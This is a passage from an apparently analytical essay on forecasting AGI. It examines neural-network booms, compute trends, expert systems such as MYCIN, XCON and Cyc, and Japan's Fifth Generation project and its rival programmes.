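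Public interest outpaced these results. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* counted more than 100 companies working on neural networks, and a meeting in San Diego drew 2,000 people. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, the DARPA study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that DARPA committed $33 million over 17 months, less than half the yearly rate the study suggested.

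### Why deep networks trained badly

In the worked example, the correction for the first weight shrank to a quarter of its size as it passed back through the hidden unit. That is the best case, because a quarter is the steepest slope this kind of unit has. If the weights are around 1, each further layer cuts the correction to a quarter or less, so after ten layers at most about a millionth is left and the early layers learn almost nothing. Larger weights can offset this, but they tend to push units to the flat ends of their curves, where the slope is near zero, or make the corrections grow out of control.

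Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, known as vanishing gradients, in 1991. Part of the solution was a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. Another part was choosing starting weights that keep signals about the same size from layer to layer. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar date the main methods for choosing these weights to 2010 and 2015. Both changes take only a few lines of code and would have run on the computers of 1990, so researchers lacked the ideas here, not the hardware to use them. Slow machines may still have delayed the discoveries, since each experiment on a deep network took so long.

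The learning theory of the time gave another reason for pessimism. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar use it to estimate that a network with 10,000 weights needs about 32 million labelled examples to guarantee that its error on new cases stays within five percentage points of its training error. LeCun's digit reader, with 9,760 adjustable weights, learned successfully from 7,291 examples. The guarantee covered the worst case, so a forecaster who treated it as a prediction would have been far too pessimistic.

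Meanwhile other methods did better. Support vector machines, which appeared in the 1990s, classify a new example by comparing it with stored training examples and adding up the weighted similarities. A computer can reliably find the best weights, whereas backpropagation may give a worse network on one run than on another. This was an advantage with a few thousand examples. But the basic method compares every training example with every other, so 10,000 examples require 100 million comparisons and a million require a trillion. It therefore suited small datasets best.

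In speech recognition, statistical methods had overtaken hand-written rules before backpropagation became popular. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM relied on how often words follow one another, using 100 million words from legal documents that IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Anyone watching this had good reason to bet on more data and faster computers, but not particularly on neural networks. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook gave neural networks one chapter out of 27.

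### Computation and data in four periods

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computation needed to train more than a hundred important systems. The first three computation figures below come from the paper's fitted trends, so an individual system could be well above or below them. The last is for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI.

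| Period | Operations to train a system | Example of training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 × 10^5 | 200 squares and circles |
| 1986 | 2 × 10^10 | 7,291 handwritten digits (1989) |
| 2012 | 10^17 | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
| Now | 5 × 10^26 | 15 trillion tokens of text (Meta's Llama 3, 2024) |

The IBM 704, on which Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron, could do 12,000 multiplications per second, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At that speed, it would have needed about 130,000 years to train a typical system of 2012. The ordinary neural-network simulators of 1988 handled about ten million connections per second and would have needed about 160 years to do the same.

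The 2012 date marks less of a break than it seems. It refers to AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin. But Sevilla and colleagues point out that neural networks of similar depth existed by 2010, and that researchers had been training networks on graphics chips, as AlexNet's creators did, since at least 2006. They found no sudden jump in computation around that time, but its growth sped up, from doubling every 21 months before 2010 to about every six months afterwards.

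### Could anyone have done the sum in 1988?

The DARPA study estimated that the human brain has 10^14 connections, each operating about 100 times a second, for a total of 10^16 connection operations per second. Typical simulators performed 10^7 per second, and a fly 10^9. The study plotted a leech, a worm, a fly and a bee on a chart of speed and storage, and noted that a human was beyond the chart's range.

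A factor of 10^9 is about 30 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a common version of Moore's law, computers would have caught up in about 2048. The study expressed hope that special chips would reach 10^12 operations per second within five or six years, which would still have left them 10,000 times too slow.

The study was about military applications, so it didn't draw this conclusion. For those applications it predicted no major hardware bottleneck for at least five years, provided that someone funded a balanced development programme. It also warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

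Nagle (1990), in an online post titled *Building a brain, revisited*, did a similar calculation and reached the opposite conclusion, that the semiconductor technology to build a brain already existed. He used Moravec's estimate that a human-equivalent robot needs to process 10^14 bits per second, and a new Motorola chip that did 200 million calculations per second, each producing 64 bits, so about 7,800 chips would be enough. Using DARPA's estimate of the brain instead, it would take about 100 million chips.

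A forecaster could have done the calculation, but the answer depended heavily on how they measured a brain. Both versions also covered only running a brain and left out the computation a machine needs to learn. At DARPA's rate, thirty years of human experience comes to about 10^25 connection operations. If training computation had kept growing as it did before 2010, the largest systems would have reached that level in about 2075. They reached it around 2023 because companies began to spend far more, and AGI did not follow at once. Brain comparisons are therefore a poor guide to the date, but they were good enough to show that typical machines in 1988 were far from sufficient, which is the question in the fourth test. The first boom failed by a wider margin. Rosenblatt knew that the brain had some ten billion nerve cells, and he presented the small number of units in his machine as a strength.

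### Failures, or the early years of the present regime?

Both booms can be read as evidence against AGI. People had a learning method that later proved powerful, worked on it for decades, and did not reach AGI. Hardware explains only part of that failure, since the fixes for vanishing gradients were simple and still took about twenty years to find. If AGI needs a few more ideas of that kind, the period from 1986 to 2012 is fair evidence of how long they can take.

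On the other reading, the booms were the slow beginning of what is happening now. LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet are recognisably the same kind of network, trained by the same method, and AlexNet had far more data and computation. This makes the method look better, but it doesn't support starting the clock in 2012. The clock would start in 1986 if the present regime began with backpropagation, giving 40 failed years, or in 1958 if it began with the perceptron, giving 68.

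A forecaster who discards those years has to argue that AGI was impossible then because the inputs were too small. The computation figures make that very plausible. But the same argument applies to 2012, the year a neural network won an image contest, because a typical system then used about five billion times less computation than the largest known run today. If the start date depends on sufficient computation, it belongs in the 2020s.

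With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the outside-view formula gives an 8% chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 if the clock starts in 1958, 10% if it starts in 1986, 14% for 2012 and 16% for 2023. With 1/300, all four chances are around 3%.

The two neural-network booms also show that being right about a method is of little help in predicting when it will succeed. Someone who decided in 1986 that backpropagation was the right method would have been correct, but would still have waited 26 years for AlexNet and at least 40 for AGI.

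## Would the expert systems of the 1980s have passed the tests?

Much of the AI money of the early 1980s went into expert systems, which learned nothing and followed rules that people got from specialists, though a few researchers kept trying to make networks learn from examples. By 1985 expert systems had matched experts in one branch of medicine and taken over a skilled job in computer manufacturing, and the method seemed to apply to any field that had experts. But people had to write the rules for each field by hand, and for the best-known system that work grew quickly.

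### How an expert system works

An expert system has three parts. The rules hold what specialists know about the subject. The facts describe the case at hand, such as one patient or one customer's order. The inference engine is the program that matches rules to facts and draws conclusions, and it contains nothing about the subject. Because the engine is separate from the rules, researchers at Stanford could remove the medical rules from MYCIN, their program for advising doctors on severe infections, and keep the rest as EMYCIN. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes EMYCIN as a shell that people could load with rules from other fields.

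An inference engine can reason in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts, applies a rule whose conditions they meet, adds the result to the facts and repeats until no rule applies. XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble computers, reasoned this way. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives one of its rules, summarized here: if XCON is assigning a power supply, the cabinet has room for one, none is available and the voltage is known, it finds a power supply of that voltage and adds it to the order.

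In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question. It finds the rules that could answer it, treats their conditions as further questions, and asks the user when no rule can settle one. This suits diagnosis, which has a limited list of answers to check. MYCIN worked backwards, much as the Logic Theorist did, but it also had to handle doubtful evidence, so every fact and rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

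Here are three invented rules, much simpler than MYCIN's own:

- Rule A: if the patient has a stiff neck and abnormal spinal fluid, the illness is meningitis (0.8).
- Rule B: if the illness is meningitis and the symptoms have lasted a week, the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
- Rule C: if the patient has lived with someone who has tuberculosis, the cause is tuberculosis (0.4).

Suppose the question is whether tuberculosis is the cause:

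1. The engine finds rules B and C. Rule B depends on whether the illness is meningitis, so the engine turns to rule A and asks the doctor about the neck and the fluid.
2. The doctor is certain about the neck (1.0) and fairly sure about the fluid (0.9). A set of conditions is only as strong as its weakest member, so the engine takes 0.9 and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8. Meningitis gets 0.72.
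3. The symptoms have certainly lasted a week. The weakest condition of rule B is now 0.72, and 0.72 × 0.5 gives tuberculosis 0.36.
4. The patient has certainly lived with a tuberculosis sufferer, so rule C gives 0.4. When two rules support one conclusion, the second closes its share of the gap that the first left: 0.36 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.62.

Lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong set out the arithmetic of steps 2 and 3. The numbers are specialists' judgements, not probabilities. Step 4 makes sense only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, because two rules that rest on the same cough would count it twice. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) reports that the method nevertheless became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. One attraction for doctors was that they could ask MYCIN to justify its recommendation.

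### How well the programs performed

Dendral, the Stanford chemistry program, was the oldest of the well-known systems. It generated possible molecular structures and tested each against the data. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that Dendral's developers could write much of their knowledge directly into the program because the rules for reading such data hardly change.

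The best evidence for MYCIN is a blind test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They gave the same written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases, taken from hospital records, to MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty and three more junior people. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received, 100 in all, without knowing who had prescribed them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

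| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Best of the five Stanford specialists | 62.5% |
| Postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% |
| Hospital resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients, so it's safer to say it matched specialists than that it beat them. It also chose drugs effective against the actual infection in all ten cases, while two of the five specialists missed one each. But someone else had examined the patients and written the summaries. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved doctors little. Hospitals never took MYCIN into routine use.

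PROSPECTOR was a Stanford Research Institute program for predicting where ore was likely to be. Its builders reported in *Science* in 1982 that it had predicted the location of molybdenum ore on a partly explored mountain in Washington State, and that drilling had confirmed the prediction. The result was impressive, but it came from a single site.

XCON had handled far more cases. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so almost every VAX computer it sold was different. Three attempts to automate order checking with ordinary programs had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built one that worked. He called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON. It completed each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

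DEC tested XCON on 50 real orders late in 1979. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that six experts found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not work out at all. DEC then put the program to work, and between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of its orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes. Two of these, wrong input and confusion by the person reporting, were not faults in XCON, so about a quarter of the orders had genuine faults. People at DEC had expected at least 90% of orders to be right by then.

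XCON's results later improved, reaching 95 to 98% accuracy over 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Bobrow and colleagues thought the early disappointment came from the word "expert", which led people to expect expertise immediately, even though any new employee needs time to learn. That comparison is too generous, because XCON relied on other people to do its learning.

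### What it took to keep XCON working

McDermott wrote the first version in three months, mostly from manuals and one engineer's explanations. It had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed.

To get the rest, he ran orders through the program and showed the results to experts. When an expert found a mistake, their conversation usually produced one rule to correct it and several others that the mistake had brought to mind. Asking for everything beforehand worked badly. The experts swore they had told him everything about two parts of the job, but they hadn't. Some requirements became clear only once the program was in use. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and phone the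 customer. Changing this took about 50 more rules.

Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition problem, and it was worse where expertise was spread across different people. At Xerox, Bobrow and his colleagues helped build Pride, a system for designing the paper path in copiers. Some engineers there could produce good designs but not analyse them, while others mainly analysed other people's designs.

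The first four figures in the table below come from McDermott's history. The fifth comes from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, a DEC employee. The sixth comes from Bobrow and colleagues, and the last from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | State of XCON |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's formal test |
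| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 models made in the US |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also covers the more complicated PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Performs well but is increasingly difficult to change |

XCON's first 750 rules took less than one person-year. The next 2,750 took more than 50 person-years, or at most about 55 rules per person-year. Some of that effort went into other work, such as making the program faster, so the rules themselves did not become fourteen times harder to write. But McDermott, who knew the system best, was far off when he guessed that he was halfway there, and nobody could have planned the spending on XCON by extrapolating a curve.

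Part of the difficulty was that rules affect one another. When several apply at once, the engine picks the most specific, so a new rule can stop an old one from ever being used. A new rule can also change a fact that another rule depends on. XCON's 750 rules in 1979 formed about 280,000 pairs, and its 6,200 rules in 1987 formed 19 million. Its builders kept most pairs from interacting by assigning each rule to a subtask, such as filling a cabinet. But the subtasks had to happen in the right order, and the builders had to enforce that order with rules too. Neumann reports that programmers had used many different tricks to do this over the years, and that people changing an old rule could not be sure of its original purpose. A reader commenting on Software Memories' *AI memories*, who described helping to move XCON into DEC, recalled that new rules would send the program into loops whose causes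 took hours to find. McDermott, however, remembered that adding rules went smoothly, at least up to 1981.

DEC also kept changing its products. Soloway and colleagues estimated that half of XCON's rules changed every year, or about 60 a week at 6,200 rules. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC and calls the upkeep the most serious drawback of the method. XCON could not update its rules by itself. Someone in a factory reported a fault on a form, an engineer traced it, and a programmer rewrote the rule. DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, largely to make this easier. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

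XCON was still worth the money to DEC, but its record counts against the hope that expert systems would grow into something more general. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the work on Dendral and MYCIN, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules would let a program match a skilled professional. XCON needed thousands of rules to handle one part of DEC's business.

### The tests as they looked in 1985

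A forecaster in 1985 would have given expert systems partial credit for breadth. There were systems for medicine, chemistry, geology and computer assembly. The oil-services company Schlumberger had a program that interpreted measurements from oil wells, and Xerox had a first version of Pride. A much-cited list of the period named ten kinds of work suited to expert systems, including planning, repair and teaching. But none of these systems could look at a patient or follow an ordinary story. They all dealt with specialist questions, and a person had to put the facts into the program's own terms first.

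Expert systems also failed badly just outside their specialities. MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases but did not represent how a disease causes a symptom, and Bobrow and colleagues noted that rules like these often do not specify their own limits. As the boom was ending, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that expert systems were "extremely brittle" outside the narrow range of their rules and that broadening them had proved "frustratingly difficult".

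The boom was most likely to mislead forecasters about generality. An expert system's engine could be reused in many fields, but each field needed its own rules. MYCIN's rules for meningitis, for example, didn't help anyone configure a computer. GPS had also needed a new table for each subject in the 1960s, and writing an expert system's rules took much more work than writing a table. Anyone watching EMYCIN take on a new subject had some reason to think that AI had found its general method, but a forecaster who asked where the money and months went would have found that they went into the rules.

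An industry analyst recalls in Software Memories that Teknowledge, which commercialised EMYCIN, demonstrated its product with a wine adviser of about 40 rules. When he suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. Bobrow and colleagues describe systems that reasoned from general principles and might one day have covered several fields, but these were too slow for practical work and existed only in research.

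Inputs were growing. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985, governments were adding more, and DEC was training its own specialists with a fourteen-week course followed by nine months of apprenticeship. But these inputs were small compared with the work needed to cover every occupation. The US government's dictionary of occupations listed about 12,000 at the time. If each needed only as much work as XCON, which did part of one job, covering them all would have taken 600,000 person-years, and many of the rules would have gone out of date before the work was finished. Polit complained that groups within DEC were competing for the few trained researchers, and he thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

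By 1985, expert systems had partly passed the test of breadth. They had passed on the growth of inputs, but not on whether those inputs were sufficient. Customers were paying for them. They failed on predictable returns and, on close inspection, on generality, and senior researchers did not expect them to lead to AGI soon. The case for restarting the clock was weaker than it had been for symbolic AI in 1965, although the products were much better. A forecaster could have seen this without the later figures on XCON, since McDermott's account dates from 1981 and Polit's from 1984.

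### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases would conclude that a rusty car had measles. In 1984 he started a project to try to fix this by writing common sense down. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and ran it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies.

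Lenat's staff used a logical language to write down facts so obvious that reference books leave them out, such as that a container is bigger than its contents. A program with that fact, and the usual sizes of toys and pens, could work out that "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. According to Communications of the ACM, Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and could even invent its own rules of thumb.

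Lenat's estimate of two thousand person-years was the best argument for optimism that a forecaster in 1985 could have found. That was only forty times the work XCON took, and a rich company or a government could have paid for it. If Lenat was right, people would have to supply the missing knowledge only once. But he had not based his estimate on a measured trend. McDermott had misjudged a far smaller body of knowledge that was mostly in manuals, and nobody had ever tried to count the contents of common sense.

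*Communications of the ACM* reports that Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those look like totals for the whole consortium, which had other projects, because 400 people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years, and Cyc was nowhere near finished by then. Common-sense statements also contradict one another. For example, there are no vampires, but Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team had to divide the knowledge into separate contexts, each internally consistent. The magazine cites the failure to build a single consistent collection as part of the reason the plan did not work.

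In 1994, with MCC in decline, the Cyc project moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987, but it never became able to learn everything else by reading.

### Knowledge written by hand and knowledge learned from text

Language models approached Lenat's problem in the opposite order, starting with reading, so no one has to interview a specialist or decide which obvious facts to record. At a generous twenty tokens per rule, all of Cyc comes to 600 million tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 25,000 times as much text. Much of that text is repetitive and some of it is false, as Senator notes of internet text in general. But a single training process covers meningitis, playpens and computer parts, which gives language models the generality that expert systems only seemed to have.

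Some of the old limits remain in 2026, mostly in a milder form. Text contains only what people wrote down, so it is a poor source for knowledge that McDermott's experts expressed only when they saw a mistake, or for a factory's habit of phoning the customer. Developers still extract knowledge from specialists by buying training problems from them, though a model can apply what it learns from these problems more widely than XCON could apply a rule.

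Brittleness has changed more. MYCIN would have looked for bacteria in a patient with a broken leg, which a language model will not do. But like expert systems, language models do not reliably indicate the limits of their knowledge, so they can give a false answer as fluently as a true one.

Language models also still don't learn from their work the way an employee does. Their connection strengths stay fixed until the developer trains them again. Brooks revisited his old column in 2025 and remarked that language models still did not adapt continually in the way a neural-network researcher had proposed in 1962. This limitation matters less than it did for XCON, because a user can give a model DEC's new parts list, or let it search for one, and the model can use the list immediately without anyone rewriting 60 rules a week. But whatever the model works out is lost afterwards unless someone saves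 it outside the model.

The newer systems are harder to maintain in one respect. DEC's programmers could find and read the rule that had caused a mistake. Senator observes that people can hardly examine the knowledge in a neural network, because it is spread over a huge number of connection strengths. A developer who wants to correct a model usually has to train it further, which can change its answers on unrelated subjects, as Cheng and colleagues found with mathematics training.

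## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project and its rivals promise and deliver?

In 1982 Japan's government set out to build computers for AI programs that reason from stored knowledge, as expert systems do. It spent about $400 million over eleven years and got fast parallel machines that hardly anyone outside the project used. The project's announcement helped set off rival programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Community. By 1984 there were five large programmes, four of them largely reactions to Japan's, that a forecaster could have cited as a sign of a new era.

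### The plan of 1981

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked JIPDEC, a non-profit body that promoted computing, what kind of computer the country should develop next. A committee began work in 1979 and held more than a hundred meetings. The name "fifth generation" implied a break with the four earlier generations, which differed from one another mainly in their electronic parts.

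JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) promised that people would speak to computers in everyday language and show them pictures. The machines would learn, draw inferences and write programs, and their intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being". JIPDEC expected them to help with energy shortages and an ageing population, and perhaps to make Japan self-sufficient in food. JIPDEC planned to complete prototypes in 1990.

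JIPDEC admitted that AI had not got beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It blamed researchers who lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers that were too slow at inference, and the labour of preparing data and programs. It considered slow computers the worst obstacle, and the project was based on that diagnosis. At about the same time, XCON's builders were finding that the labour of preparing data and programs was the bigger problem.

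MITI presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) the next year to carry it out. The main target was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second.

The institute's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, later said that the plans had become much more modest by the launch. ICOT had dropped machine translation as a goal, because no one could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years and Japanese companies were already developing simpler translation systems. It had also dropped much of its pattern-recognition research, which an earlier MITI project had pursued for ten years. David Kahaner, an American numerical analyst who followed the project from Tokyo, reported Fuchi's speech in *Scientific Information Bulletin* (Yamamoto and Barron, 1992). Kahaner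 thought the "impossibly high expectations" were Western, not Japanese. This is only partly fair, since JIPDEC had published the claim about human intelligence and Fuchi sat on its committee. But a forecaster who looked at the measurable target would have seen that ICOT was promising speed rather than any particular ability.

### Logic programming

ICOT's researchers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out how to answer questions from them. They began with Prolog, the best-known language of this kind. A Prolog program can be as short as this:

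- parent(ann, ben).
- parent(ben, carl).
- grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

The sign ":-" means "if", so the last line makes X a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks for Ann's grandchildren:

1. The computer matches the question to the grandparent rule and sets X to Ann. It now has to find a child of Ann, and then a child of that child.
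2. It finds in the list of facts that Ann is a parent of Ben.
3. It finds that Ben is a parent of Carl, and answers "Carl".

Each successful match counts as one logical inference, so the answer takes three. The same program can find Carl's grandparents without any new instructions. If Ann had a thousand children, a thousand processors could each look up one child's children, which is why logic seemed to suit parallel machines.

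ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future computing. On this view, understanding a sentence and diagnosing a fault both consist of many inference steps, so a computer that takes more steps per second can do more of what an intelligent person does. ICOT could therefore set a numerical target for steps per second, which the symbolic researchers of the 1960s had never had.

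But inferences per second measure how fast a machine takes steps, not whether the steps lead to an answer. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a much faster machine can search only slightly further, and speed cannot supply a fact that nobody has written down. ICOT could therefore predict how fast its hardware would run but not what the hardware would make possible, and the third test requires the second kind of prediction.

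### What ICOT built

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives official figures showing that MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion in the three after that, and 3.6 billion in an extra year for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. Most of the growth came early. The yearly budget rose from 470 million yen at the start to 5.1 billion in 1984 (Creative Computing, 1984), then averaged 5.5 billion over the next four years. The participating companies lent researchers but, by 1984, had contributed no money.

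Prolog was hard to run in parallel, so ICOT designed a new language, KL1. When several rules fit a question, a KL1 program commits to one and drops the others. This made it easier to coordinate many processors, but programmers had to write the search through alternatives that Prolog does automatically.

| | Plan of 1981 | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | About 1,000 in one prototype | Five designs, with up to 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 |
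| Inferences per second | 100 million to 1 billion | About 100 to 250 million |
| Machine translation | A basic application | Dropped as a goal before the launch |
| Other applications | Speech, pictures, answering questions, solving problems | More than twenty demonstrations, mostly small prototypes |

The processor counts come from *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* (PIM stands for "parallel inference machine"). ICOT reported using about 1,000 processors "in total", which is the sum for all five designs, so no single machine had the planned number. The higher speed comes from *What is PIM?*, which estimates 250 million steps per second for the 512-processor machine on the simple task of joining lists. In 1992, however, Kahaner thought the latest machine was on the verge of 100 million steps per second and doubted whether it could sustain that speed in a real application.

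ICOT demonstrated programs for laying out circuits, analysing proteins, reasoning about legal cases and proving theorems. Some ran dozens or even hundreds of times faster than on one processor. But Kahaner found few real applications, and when he asked people in Japanese industry how the project had affected them, they politely answered "not much". Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, had looked for use of the project's work in customers' problems, computer makers' products and other branches of computer science. He found little in any of them, though he saw promising signs in legal reasoning and theorem proving.

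### Why ordinary computers won

The largest PIM was designed to run at about 17 million cycles per second. In 1992 DEC began selling computers with its Alpha chip, a general-purpose processor that ran at about 150 million. The comparison is rough, because ICOT's chips had special instructions that did more inference per cycle. But ICOT's own processors had become about four times faster at one-step-at-a-time inference every three years. If ordinary chips improved at that rate while ICOT's stayed the same, they would erase a fourfold lead in three years. Makers of ordinary chips could also spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of customers, whereas ICOT and its partners had built only about 500 of their earlier personal machines.

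The software had a similar problem, because KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's hardware and people abroad could not use them. MITI decided in 1992 to give away more than 70 programs, and ICOT then spent two years moving KL1 to ordinary workstations. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared the workstation version with the special machines. By then ICOT itself was treating ordinary computers as the way to reach users. Cheaper workstations had already ruined the American companies that built computers for Lisp, then the main language of AI.

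Fuchi said in 1992 that the project had achieved at least as much as he had hoped, and that its results would need another five years to mature. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He also valued the researchers it had trained and their contacts abroad. Kahaner agreed about the training. Japanese computer science had been weak when the project began, and almost 200 researchers passed through ICOT before returning to their own organisations.

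These were real gains, but many of the evaluators were not neutral. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, compared the evaluation workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as one logic programmer after another praised the project and urged the officials to extend it. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed several of ICOT's claims but warned that outsiders did not consider them proven.

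Fuchi was right that parallel computers would become important, but he thought people would need inference technology to use them for more than "merely scaled-up matrix calculations". Deep learning consists largely of such calculations and runs on parallel chips first developed for computer graphics. A forecaster who agreed with him about parallel machines could therefore still have backed the wrong kind of AI.

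### The American response

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, describes the plan as a pyramid, with chips and parallel computers at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. Congress wanted concrete objectives and milestones, so DARPA rewrote the plan around three military applications:

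- For the Army, a land vehicle that would drive itself, using machine vision.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would understand speech and advise a pilot in flight.
- For the Navy, a battle-management system that would understand ordinary language and help commanders plan.

Expert systems were to support all three, and DARPA hoped to develop a general-purpose one. Like JIPDEC, DARPA assumed that the main thing missing was computing power.

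Saul Amarel, who took over the responsible DARPA office in 1985, doubted that general systems were feasible. A vision system built for driving, for example, did not work for manufacturing. DARPA dropped the land vehicle at the end of 1987, although related work at Carnegie Mellon helped later self-driving research. Contractors also struggled to meet the main projects' milestones. Speech recognition and language understanding did better and moved from the laboratory into military and commercial use. Salisbury credits faster computers and help from linguists.

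Budget politics hurt the programme too. Congress took $47.5 million from DARPA's budget at the end of 1985, and a law to reduce the federal deficit then forced further cuts on the Pentagon. The figures in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) show where AI research gained and lost, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
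| DARPA, basic AI research | 22 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied AI research | 56 | 138 | 136 | 151 |

DARPA cut its spending on basic AI research by $8 million in 1988, but civilian agencies made up the difference, and DARPA's spending on applied AI research grew by about $15 million. So the cuts of 1987 and 1988 hit particular projects and laboratories while total federal spending on AI research kept rising, though much more slowly than before. These figures don't cover what happened after 1988. DARPA never released its plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, and it stopped mentioning the program in its annual reports and to Congress. By 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared, and the agency had turned to supercomputers for numerical work.

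The failure of the general systems is evidence against the assumption that symbolic AI mainly needed faster machines. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the computers of 1990 were still far less powerful than later ones, and a different method could make better use of more computing power.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American computer and chip companies formed the MCC consortium in 1982 to compete with Japan. MCC housed Cyc and spent its $500 million on AI as well as chip packaging, software and computer-aided design. It produced some useful technology, but its members voted to dissolve it in 2000.

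Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983, after a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference. It had about £350 million for five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The money went to chips, software engineering, user interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a British name for expert systems and related work. Alvey got universities and companies to work together, but it did not create a British computer industry that could compete with America's or Japan's, and no programme of similar size followed it.

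The European Community's ESPRIT programme started in 1984 with about 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for its first five years. The Community and the participating companies each paid half. ESPRIT lasted until 1998, but it covered most of information technology and AI was only one of its subjects, so its survival is weak evidence about AI.

### What the race told a forecaster

These programmes are separate pieces of evidence for a new era in AI only to the extent that governments chose to fund them independently. Suppose one government's independent decision to back the field doubles the odds that a new era has begun. Five such decisions would multiply the odds by 32, but if the other four governments merely followed the first, all five decisions together would only about double them.

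Evidence from the time suggests that Japan's rivals were mostly imitating it. *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), a Canadian government publication, observed that advocates in other countries were justifying their research proposals "by comparison to the Japanese program". In the United States the leading advocate was Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped invent expert systems. Communications of the ACM reports that he campaigned for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems, and he co-founded three companies. Reagan's government was already inclined to spend on military technology and feared losing its lead to Japan.

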